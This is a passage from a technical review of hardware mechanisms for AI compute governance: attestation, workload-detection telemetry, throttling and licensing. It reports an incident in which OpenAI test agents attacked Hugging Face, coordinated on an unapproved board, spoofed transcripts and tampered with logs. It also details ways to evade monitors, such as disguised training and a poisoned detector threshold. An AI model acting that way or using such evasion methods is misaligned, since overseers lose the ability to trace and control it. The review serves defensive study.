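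This proposal would also let an investigator trace a chip to its owner. Each chip would generate a private key that never leaves it, and a registry would hold the matching public key. An investigator could then check a signed report against an ownership record. On the example server, however, all eight keys would lead to the operator. To identify the training customer, the investigator would still need the operator's rental records and would have to rely on the operator for their accuracy.

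A developer could also spread one training run over several cloud providers, so that no single report looked large. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want chips to report which other chips they connect to, or to refuse connections above a set number. But a developer who altered just a few chips could use them to pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, called flexHEG, which puts the record-keeping in a separate chip. This chip, an open-source "guarantee processor", would sit between the accelerator and everything else, inside an enclosure that wipes the secret keys if anyone tampers with it. As data leaves the accelerator, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt recording how the data was produced.

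Guarantee processors can combine receipts and leave out details. If accelerators 0 to 3 each contributed 2 × 10²² operations to a model, the combined receipt would show a total of 8 × 10²². An inspector enforcing a limit of 10²³ could receive a receipt confirming only that the total was below the limit. The physics group could similarly prove that a set of chips did no AI work in a particular month. A developer might disguise the results of earlier computation as training data, so that the receipts omitted that computation. This problem is unsolved, but Petrie and colleagues think it is probably solvable.

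| Proposal | What keeps the record | What it records | What it relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates (Baker and colleagues) | System software on the chips | The declared type of work, and the code, weights and data | Every chip in the cluster running the required software |
| Reporting mechanisms (O'Gara and colleagues) | Meters and a security module in the chip | Amount and type of computation, and connected chips | Meters and keys that the chip's owner can't alter |
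| flexHEG (Petrie and colleagues) | A separate guarantee processor | How each result was produced | An enclosure that resists tampering |

### What exists so far

Most of these systems are still proposals, though secure boot and confidential computing are on the market. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. It also names two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on signed records of how a model was trained.

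EQTY Lab's method extends attestation past launch. Keys in the host processor and GPU sign both a record of the software present at launch and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data the job loads later. An auditor with complete logs could use the signatures to check what ran. But the developer could still train another model with ordinary software and produce no record. The method also depends on trusted execution environments, which an operator with physical access may be able to break.

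Tamper-resistant enclosures exist, but for other kinds of chip. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. These protect small chips that handle encryption keys. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure would have to release heat while still keeping attackers out.

Checking a job's code, models and data is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, even when the inspector can trust the system software. They expect the technical methods to be vulnerable to evasion until there is substantial progress.

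Building the guarantee processor into accelerators would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if chip makers had started in April 2025, the change would not be complete before about the end of 2028. Replacing the network card in existing servers with one that does the guarantee processor's job might be quicker.

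### A test case from July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

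The investigators could attribute much of the activity to individual agents. According to a second-hand account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. Counting them required telling the agents' work apart. But a record is poor evidence of what an agent did if the agent can alter it. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says that agents tried to tamper with logs.

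Tags on the accelerators would probably have added little. If many agents sent their requests to the same model server, their work would have shared a channel number, like the batched requests of the inference service's users. A tag on each sandbox's network traffic would have been more useful. If the host had set it and logged it outside the sandbox, investigators could have matched each connection to a sandbox even when the transcript was false. But Hugging Face could not have read the tag, because such identifiers don't normally leave the operator's systems.

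The tag would also have identified the agent that sent a command, but that agent may have been following a plan that another agent had posted on the board. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a research design, the Trusted Agent Platform, that would record more than the sender. It checks every network request and tool use against a policy, then adds an entry to a tamper-evident log that links the result to the agent and the input it received. With such a log, investigators could have followed an idea from one agent to the next, unless the agents had broken into the logging system.

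Finding the responsible company didn't require this detail, because all the agents were OpenAI's. METR's remaining questions were mostly about causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, whether they colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A workload certificate could help identify a model and the training run that produced it. Investigators would still need to study the model's transcripts and run experiments to find out why it behaved as it did.

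### Who should be able to read the records

A permanent record of who computed what would be valuable to many people besides investigators. Competitors could learn how a company trains its models, and a government could learn what its critics use AI for. O'Gara and colleagues add that a central collection of such records would attract attackers, and that fear of leaks might push developers to work faster and take less care over safety. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to give government agencies access to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

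Supporters of hardware records reply that the rules could cover only the largest clusters, which would exclude individuals and most companies. They also want chips to release as little information as possible, with the owner's knowledge, and to use open designs so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. Chips could also enforce agreed rules themselves without reporting anything. That would protect secrets better, but Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules could have great power over how people use the chips, at very little cost.

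Petrie and colleagues also concede that early versions of flexHEG could not offer complete privacy. In the original vision, authorities would not have known where the chips were or what they were doing. The researchers now expect that inspectors would have to visit some of the devices, which would require a registry of owners and locations.

These replies work better for checking compliance than for tracing an attack. An inspector can confirm that a cluster stayed below a limit without learning who used it, so a brief receipt is enough. But the company whose website was attacked at 2:14 needs the tenant's name, and a receipt that omits it for privacy would not help.

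Deciding how long to keep the records is also difficult. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could store programs and test them again once their methods improve, which might deter developers who expect to fool today's checks. But the longer the records exist, the more chances someone has to steal or misuse them. An operator could encrypt the records that link jobs to tenants, release them only under a court order, and delete them after a year. However, if a company took 13 months to discover that an AI agent had broken in, the operator could no longer tell whose agent it was.

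## Checking a workload's label against its measured behaviour

Suppose the company behind the inference service starts training a new model on accelerator 6 at night. The channel identifier doesn't change and still identifies the right tenant, but the description "inference" is now false. To detect this, the operator can infer a label from the chip's behaviour and investigate if it doesn't match the description.

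### What training does that inference doesn't

When a model answers a request, data goes through its layers in a forward pass. Training starts with the same forward pass and adds two steps. The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate how the error would change with each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. A model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 14 billion operations for a forward pass on one token, so training on that token takes about 42 billion.

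Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this threefold difference in arithmetic as a constraint that no disguise can remove. That is right for a given number of tokens, but a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens are processed. An inference service that processed three times as many tokens as a training run would do the same amount of arithmetic.

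A power reading can't establish how many operations a chip performed, because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured values from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on A100 GPUs, depending mostly on the number format. So 19.5 joules could power 1 trillion operations at the highest value or about 25 trillion at the lowest. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. With the most restrictions on the operator, including an inspector who could rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

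The pattern of current over time is more informative than the total. An optimizer update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the current drops briefly during each update. In a large training run, the chips also stop calculating about once a second to combine their results.

A measurement at a single moment would miss these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio fell within the range for training. For example, processing a long prompt can have almost the same ratio as training.

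### Nine readings a second apart

Rahman and Tajdari used measurements that NVIDIA's GPUs already report through a management library called NVML. They read nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. None of these reveals a model's weights or data.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as simulation and rendering. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

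They calculated 166 features for each stretch of a recording, including average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified the stretch. In the version they recommend for practical use, one forest predicts whether the work is machine learning, and another predicts whether it is training. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so it can't classify work simply by matching the amounts a particular model uses.

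With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It was right more than 99% of the time when trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth. When it was trained on only one consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar disguises

The paper introduces the 98.2% figure as a result for undisguised work, but the figure covers 1,396 runs, so it must include most of the disguised ones. The classifier could also learn a disguise from some runs and then recognise it in others.

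Rahman and Tajdari ran a harder test too. They sorted their disguises into 20 families, removed one family from the classifier's examples, and checked how often it detected training in that family. They repeated this for each family:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All kinds of work, pooled | 98.2% accuracy |
| Unseen families, except those designed with knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% detected on average |
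| All 20 unseen families | 92.2% detected on average |
| The two families designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87% and 43% detected |

Gargiulo and Kulp later confused two of these results, giving 98.2% as the average for all 20 unseen families.

Even the 92.2% average overstates the protection, because it gives equal weight to every family of disguises the researchers invented, whereas someone hiding a training run would choose the most effective disguise available. The classifier detected less than 90% of the training in five families. In one of those, it detected only 59%, even though the disguise required no knowledge of how the classifier worked. Once the classifier had examples of a family, however, it detected all of that family's runs.

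Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it in unseen families. This is encouraging because the largest models need many GPUs, but the tests used no more than eight, all in one machine. They also didn't include inference with many simultaneous users, which the service on accelerators 4 to 6 runs.

### A probe on the power cable

NVML's readings pass through software that the machine's operator controls, but Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe avoids that software. They used it to make 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on an H200. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks such as sorting and matrix multiplication.

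The classifier was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen, while always guessing "training" would have been right only 55% of the time. That accuracy came from sampling the current about 10 million times a second, but keeping only one sample in 256 still gave about 95%, so an inspector might not need such fast equipment.

They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. For three of these, a classifier that had learned only the other disguises detected at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, it detected 48–88%. That disguise mixes small, brief updates into a long stream of inference, so the updates barely affect the recording's averages.

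Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip in current during an update:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

If the median is 100 and the lowest average is 32, the depth is 0.68, which is typical for this disguise. The rule changes a label from "inference" to "training" if the depth is above a threshold (0.32 in this test) and most of the signal during the dip is at low frequencies. The frequency condition keeps ordinary pauses from triggering the rule. Detection rose to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule for a disguise they already knew, so this result is only weak evidence of how well it would work on a new one.

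The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the four models for which the paper gives figures. A training run that would otherwise take ten days would take 14 to 33 days. The delay would matter a lot to a developer with a deadline and few chips, but less to one with chips to spare.

The study's inference recordings covered models reading prompts but not writing answers. Kimpson tried two published versions of the classifier on new H200 recordings. The version trained on the disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled all genuine prompt reading as training. The other version made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the three shared runs. Kimpson's equipment sampled the current differently, which may explain part of these results.

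### Ten training runs among a thousand jobs

An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Rahman and Tajdari report that theirs detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 jobs that tenants have declared as something other than training, and ten of them are in fact training. If those rates apply once to each job, the expected results are:

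| | Undeclared training | Honest work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 30.3 | 40.2 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 959.7 | 959.8 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

About 25% of flagged jobs (9.9 ÷ 40.2) are therefore training, and the rest belong to honest tenants. According to the paper, 97.4% of the classifier's "training" labels were correct, but more than 60% of the runs it tested were training. If the ten training jobs used the disguise that the classifier detected only 43% of the time, about four would be flagged, and only about 12% of flagged jobs would be training.

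The 3.06% also appears to apply to each 30-second window, not to a whole job. A one-hour job has 120 windows, so if errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during an honest job of that length would be 1 − 0.9694¹²⁰, or about 98%. The operator could wait until several windows in a row looked like training before raising an alarm. This works if the errors are scattered at random, but some honest jobs may resemble training all the time, and waiting wouldn't help with those.

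Raising the classifier's threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud providers to prefer a high threshold, to avoid bothering legitimate customers, and regulators to prefer a low one. Thirty false alarms would be tolerable if the operator responded to each with a question and a second measurement, but much harder to justify if it shut down every flagged job.

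### Comparing a job with its own declaration

The classifiers above need examples of training workloads. Kimpson tested a method that needs only recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different from them. This suits checking labels well, because the operator only wants to know whether the job matches its description.

Kimpson fitted the detector to the current drawn by an H200 GPU while a small language model read prompts, wrote text or sat idle. On another day, the GPU ran 188 usable episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, hidden among text generation. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. The detector found every episode, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

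The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours, which included less than half an hour of honest text generation. The generation caused no alarms, but it was too brief to rule out a false-alarm rate of about six an hour. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade it.

An alarm from this method means only that the work was undeclared. The physics simulation on accelerators 4 to 6 would probably keep the alarm on unless the inspector had recorded it too. Recordings from one day may not be enough. In a smaller test, the detector used a reference from a single session and flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days.

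An operator could also sabotage the reference by training while the inspector records it. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a calibration recording scored above it. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones filled that top 5%. This raised the threshold, and the detector completely missed the hidden run that most resembled honest work.

The faulty detector raised no extra alarms on honest work, so the inspector would have had no sign of a problem. Testing it with openly run training wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training. The inspector would need to test it with training as hard to spot as the kind an operator might hide.

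### Who controls the measurement

The operator can monitor the inference service, the simulation and the AI agent's container through NVML, because those tenants can't change the readings that the host's driver collects. The training customer runs its own driver and could presumably falsify the readings from accelerators 0 to 3, so the operator would need to measure those accelerators from outside the virtual machine.

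If an outside inspector distrusts the operator, Rahman and Tajdari say that telemetry needs three protections in hardware. An external probe replaces some of them:

| Protection | What it prevents | If the inspector owns an external probe |
|---|---|---|
| A protected path for reading the counters | Software reporting invented values | Not needed, because the probe measures the current directly |
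| A signed channel that rejects old readings | Someone replacing the readings with a recording of permitted work | Still needed between the probe and the inspector |
| Verified monitoring software | Someone installing a classifier that approves everything | Not needed if the classifier runs on the inspector's own computer |

Rahman and Tajdari's results against a dishonest operator depend on protected reading paths and attested monitoring firmware. Neither exists yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham.

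The inspector would have to attach a probe to each GPU's cables, seal it against tampering and probably keep someone on site to guard it. Kimpson's probe did not measure the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot.

A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second, and searched the readings for the regular cycle of a large training run. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a day. In small-scale training experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

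Other work with a similar cycle also triggers this detector. A whole-building meter wouldn't show which accelerator or tenant was responsible, so the operator couldn't use it alone to check the label on accelerator 6.

Readings from different places can still complement each other. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a metered socket and found that some ways of disguising a workload made the parts outside the GPU draw 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's telemetry didn't include this extra power.

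### When neither the host nor the chip can be trusted

Monfared and colleagues, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider an operator who may have altered both the host and the GPU's firmware. The inspector can't trust any reading from the machine and has no probe on its cables. They propose that the inspector send tasks with checkable answers to the GPU and time the replies. A reply takes longer if another job is using the parts of the chip that the task needs.

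Three of the paper's tasks keep the GPU working continuously: a search for inputs to a hash function, a long chain of calculations that the chip can't do in parallel, and large matrix multiplications. All three increased power use, and the paper reports that continuous tasks noticeably slowed language models running on the same chip.

The fourth task tests memory. The inspector fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later sends a random number at an unpredictable moment. To answer, the GPU must combine that number with scattered pieces of the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it pushed out part of the data, and the delay revealed this.

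The memory test barely slows other work, but it takes up most of the GPU's memory, so the inference service on the example server would have little room left for its model. The test would suit an inspector who wants to confirm that a chip is nearly idle.

A late reply also doesn't show whether the competing job was training or inference. A prompt reply could come from the wrong chip, because the numerical fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues propose identifies only the GPU's model. An operator could therefore have an idle accelerator answer for a busy one of the same model. Monfared and colleagues leave alarm thresholds to future work and report no false-positive or false-negative rates, so an operator couldn't yet estimate how many jobs the method would wrongly flag.

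## Slowing or stopping only the labelled workload

If the readings suggest that the inference service is secretly training a model on accelerator 5, the operator can suspend the service's channels and let the physics simulation continue, because the two jobs have separate channels. Switching off the chip would stop both jobs. Liu and colleagues' system already switches channels on and off, and XSched can suspend one job's queue while another keeps running.

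Both methods rely on software on the host, so they fail if an AI agent has taken over the host or if the operator is the suspect. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, therefore put the controls in the GPU's memory system, where no software can reach them. Their adversary may be an AI model that can run any code on the host or a person with physical access to the machine, but they assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits.

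They propose slowing a suspect model because people may not know whether it is dangerous. Slowing it delays any harm, giving people time to investigate, or forces its user to switch to a smaller, less capable model. If an agent's speed depended entirely on how fast its model generates text, cutting the model's speed by 80% would lengthen a 10-minute attack to 50 minutes. On the example server, the cut would have to apply to the chips that run the agent's language model, not to accelerator 7.

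### Four controls in the memory system

Each control reduces something that a language model needs:

- **Cache size.** The simulated chip's L2 cache has 16 ways. A mask stops the cache from putting new data in some of them, as on host processors.
- **Cache latency.** A buffer holds each request for up to 1,600 extra clock cycles before it enters the L2 cache.
- **Cache bandwidth.** A counter limits how often each part of the L2 cache may send a reply.
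- **Shared-memory access rate.** Each multiprocessor has a small, fast memory that its threads share. It has 32 banks, which can normally all respond in the same cycle. The control makes banks take turns, so that as few as four respond at once.

Ma and Forzani tested the controls in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, with settings that resemble an A100. They ran the matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's time. When a model processes a prompt, it handles thousands of tokens together. When it writes an answer, it handles one new token for each request. The table shows how much performance each control removed when it left one-eighth of the resource, or made the cache's latency eight times as long:

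| Control | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in token generation | Time to settle | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | Not measured | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 cycles | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access rate | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles | None |

During prompt processing, many multiprocessors reuse the same data, so a smaller cache makes them read from main memory far more often. They also have plenty of arithmetic to do while they wait, which hides longer latency. Token generation does little arithmetic with each piece of data, so longer latency slows it down.

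Cutting the cache size is the slowest to take effect because a new mask doesn't clear data already in the cache. Ma and Forzani convert the 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 MHz it is about 57 microseconds. Either delay would be short enough, since detecting a suspicious job takes seconds.

A flip-flop stores one bit, so even 10,000 of them are negligible on a chip with billions of transistors. The figure for cache latency looks too low, though, because it covers a buffer for only one request in each of the cache's 40 banks. If every request waited 1,000 cycles, each bank could accept only one request per 1,000 cycles, and prompt processing would nearly stop. In the simulation, prompt processing barely slowed, so the simulated cache presumably let many requests wait at once, which would take a much larger buffer.

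Controls can also work together. If two controls each halved performance and acted independently, the pair would leave a quarter of it. Most pairs leave more, because a job that is already waiting for one resource loses little by waiting for another. During prompt processing, however, a smaller cache combined with slower main memory leaves less than a quarter, since the smaller cache makes the job depend more on main memory. (Ma and Forzani's formula for this effect has the wrong sign if it uses performance, as they describe, but the right one if it uses running time.)

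All these results come from simulation. Ma and Forzani used a real A100 only to check that their chosen operations were typical. To estimate the effect on three complete models, including Llama 3 70B, they added up the simulated times of five main operations and left out the small ones. They expect newer GPUs to respond similarly but didn't simulate any. The shared-memory control is slightly more developed because Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, also wrote it in RTL, the kind of code engineers turn into a circuit.

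### Selection by sensitivity

Ma and Forzani call their controls workload-selective, but the controls don't select jobs by owner or label. They adapted their cache mask from Intel's but left out the class number, so it limits the cache "globally without processor ID input". Every job on the chip loses access to the same cache ways, and only the jobs that needed them slow down.

Ma and Forzani tested the controls' selectivity by applying them to six of NVIDIA's sample programs for scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model, but switching off multiprocessors slowed nearly everything. They had also tried reducing the clock speed of the chip's internal network, which cut prompt processing by 87%, but they set clock controls aside because these also affect other work.

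The shared-memory control did slow one sample program, FDTD3d, which repeatedly updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours. Many physics codes work this way, so the control could well slow the simulation on accelerator 5 too. The samples also ran at their default settings, which may need less cache than a full-size simulation. Ma and Forzani compared each program with its own normal speed, and they report no test in which a language model and another program shared the chip.

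A job's sensitivity to cache size is also a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Two similar language models would slow down about equally, even if one was breaking into a website and the other was helping with homework. The forward pass in training handles many tokens at once, much like prompt processing, so a smaller cache would presumably slow a legitimate training job as well. The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining might have kept most of its speed if the mining program mainly did arithmetic and seldom used the cache.

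Chip makers could also use these differences in sensitivity to limit a chip permanently. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) describes how export rules could specify gaming chips whose architecture limits their AI performance. It also found that a redesigned chip could comply with existing rules and still generate tokens 27% faster than a restricted baseline chip, so it matters which resource the rules limit. But a permanent limit applies to trusted users too, whereas the Princeton controls leave the chip at full speed until someone turns them on.

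### What a per-job tag would add

If each request carried a tag, the cache could apply a different limit to each job. The inference service might fill only two ways of accelerator 5's cache while the simulation used all 16. The extra storage would be small. Each setting has eight levels and takes 3 bits, so settings for 16 jobs in 40 cache banks would need 1,920 flip-flops. Carrying the tag through the chip's internal network and queues would probably require more changes. Delayed requests would also need their own queue, or the simulation's requests would get stuck behind them.

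Even then, the simulation might slow down. In Ma and Forzani's tests, a smaller cache greatly increased reads from main memory, and on a shared chip the simulation would have to compete with that traffic. Adding latency instead reduced congestion during token generation by spreading out the model's requests, which would leave more of the memory system free for the simulation.

A designer could also single out a job by its place on the chip. Each MIG instance has its own part of the L2 cache, and Ma and Forzani's circuits sit in the individual cache banks, so a modified design could slow only one instance's banks. The shared-memory control sits inside each multiprocessor, and Ma and Forzani note that it could slow some multiprocessors while the rest run normally. That control would suit any sharing method that gives each job its own multiprocessors.

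None of these changes would let the hardware slow a single user of the inference service, because a whole batch carries one identifier. The service's software would have to remove the suspicious user's requests from the batch.

### Licences and off-switches

Licences and off-switches usually apply to a whole chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates each of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI as currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible but has no working prototype), or speculative. Ansari found that mechanisms for enforcing rules in hardware were among the least mature.

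In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each control some of the logic that the chip needs to work. A licence would operate roughly like this:

1. A block generates a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. The licensing authority signs a licence for a certain amount of computation.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and adds the amount to its allowance.
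4. Each computation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block disables the logic it controls.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no enclosure protects them. A cheaper option is to set a maximum on the counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined adversary, because firmware can access the counters.

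Ansari rates on-chip metering of this kind as requiring R&D. According to one estimate in the review, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to become widespread.

| Method | What it slows or stops | Effect on the simulation on accelerator 5 | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending channels or queues | One job | Keeps running | Works on existing GPUs |
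| Ma and Forzani's controls | Every job that needs the reduced resource | May slow down | Simulated |
| The same controls with a per-job tag | One job | May face more competition for main memory | Hypothetical |
| Licence with an off-switch | The whole chip | Stops | Requires R&D |

Licences and throttles also respond differently when communication fails. A throttle that an outside authority controls acts only when a command arrives, so an agent that controlled the host's network could try to block the command. A licensed chip stops when its allowance runs out, so the agent gains nothing by blocking messages. But a network fault or an attack on the licensing authority could stop every legitimate job on the chip. A designer could combine the two methods so that a chip with an expired licence slowed down but kept running.

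### False alarms, misuse and evasion

Detectors can raise false alarms, which would slow an honest customer's work. Ma and Forzani answer that the operator can slow a job less when the detection is less certain. A job run at half speed for ten minutes loses five minutes of work, and the circuits can change the speed level in one cycle. Shutting the job down could lose all work since its last saved state.

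This is a good answer for the simulation, which has no deadline, but a weaker one for the inference service, whose users expect quick replies. It also leaves out some of the harm to jobs that run in step across several chips. If a false alarm halved the speed of accelerator 2, the customer's training job would slow down on all of accelerators 0 to 3.

Whoever controls the trigger could misuse it. Ma and Forzani leave mostly open who that would be, but they outline two possible triggers. One is a classifier on the chip, which would need no outside messages but depends on researchers getting better at interpreting what a model is doing. The other is a signed command from a trusted authority. The signature would show that the command came from someone with the key, but not that the command was justified. Someone who stole the key could slow a competitor's chips, and a moderate slowdown might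 pass for an ordinary fault.

Ma and Forzani criticise full-chip off-switches as a single point of failure, but using one signing key for many chips would create the same problem. Manufacturers could require signatures from two independent parties, or make each cut expire after an hour. Both measures would make misuse harder, but also make it harder to respond to a real emergency. States would find it difficult to agree on the parties, and Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through hardware.

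Adding a per-job tag would create another way to evade the controls. If the kernel driver assigned the tags, an agent that had taken over the host could give its own work the simulation's tag, and the chip would slow the wrong job. Ma and Forzani's global controls don't distinguish between jobs. This makes them harder for software to evade, because there is no tag to forge, but it also means they can't reliably spare other jobs on the chip.

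A model might also rewrite its GPU programs to suit a throttled chip. Ma and Forzani expect this to gain little, because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware and would still be short of whatever resource the control had cut. They didn't test a program optimised for a throttled chip. Their results suggest one way to evade the latency control, which cut performance by 80% when the model handled 128 tokens at once but by only 3% with 4,096. A service with enough waiting requests could use larger batches to recover much of its total output, although each user might wait longer. The authority could respond by also cutting the cache size, which slows large batches, but each added control makes it more likely that neighbouring workloads will slow too.

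Ma and Forzani regard a switch to a smaller model as the intended result. But an operator with enough hardware could keep the large model and use more chips. Five chips at 20% of their normal speed can do about as much as one at full speed, if they lose little time communicating. The operator could also move the job to older chips that don't have the controls.

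## Which safety properties need tags the workload cannot alter

How much protection a tag needs depends on what people use it for. A per-job throttle would slow the wrong job if an AI agent could put the simulation's tag on its own work, but probably nobody would be worse off if the physics group called its simulation a weather model. Much of the relevant theory dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when organisations were starting to share large computers among users who didn't trust one another.

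### Three conditions for a reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that studied the problem. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel considered a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program. A hostile tenant on the example server is in the same position.

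The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- Programs can't tamper with it.
- It checks every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson describes a system that failed all three conditions. On the Honeywell HIS 635, the hardware checked memory accesses to keep each user's program inside its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended. Anderson's rule is that any program exempt from the check is part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions. GCOS III had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

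The GPU's kernel driver on the example server is in a similar position. It writes the page tables that separate the simulation from the inference service, so it is part of the mechanism, and an error in it can break that separation even when the tag is accurate. El-Hadedy's WADJET gate comes closer to meeting the conditions. It controls the only route to the accelerator's registers and is simple enough for a formal proof, but the accelerator it protects is also far simpler than a GPU.

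Hiring people to attack the system can't substitute for meeting the third condition. Anderson points out that such a team may find flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown.

A reference monitor depends on other protections. Anderson assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, that the hardware works, and that guards or locks protect the machine. The monitor therefore can't detect a thief who logs in with a stolen password.

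### Confinement

Controlling what a program can read doesn't control what it does with the data afterwards. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without it leaking the data to the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer has evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

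Suppose the training customer pays the physics group to clean its data with a program the group wrote. Lampson distinguishes three kinds of channel through which the program could leak the data:

- **Storage.** The program could write the data to a file that the group can read. It could also send one bit at a time by opening or closing a file, if the group can test whether the file is in use.
- **Legitimate channels.** The group has to receive a bill. If the bill can be any whole number of GPU-seconds from 1 to 1,024, it can carry 10 bits, so 26 bills could carry a 256-bit encryption key.
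- **Covert channels.** The program could vary how hard it uses the machine, and another of the group's programs could measure the slowdown.

The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson considers this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. A weaker rule lets the confined program call others if each one is either trusted or also confined. The AI agent's sandbox can therefore leak data through any service the agent can reach that is neither trusted nor confined.

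The bill and the covert channels need a further rule, which Lampson calls masking. The customer, not the program, must determine what goes into them. The customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the system could hold the program to a fixed pattern of use by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. Lampson warns that this may use a lot of resources. Limiting how fast a channel can carry data would use fewer, if the customer can accept some leakage. Such a limit, like a limit on the length of a model's answers, would protect the model's weights much better than it would protect an encryption key.

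### Noninterference

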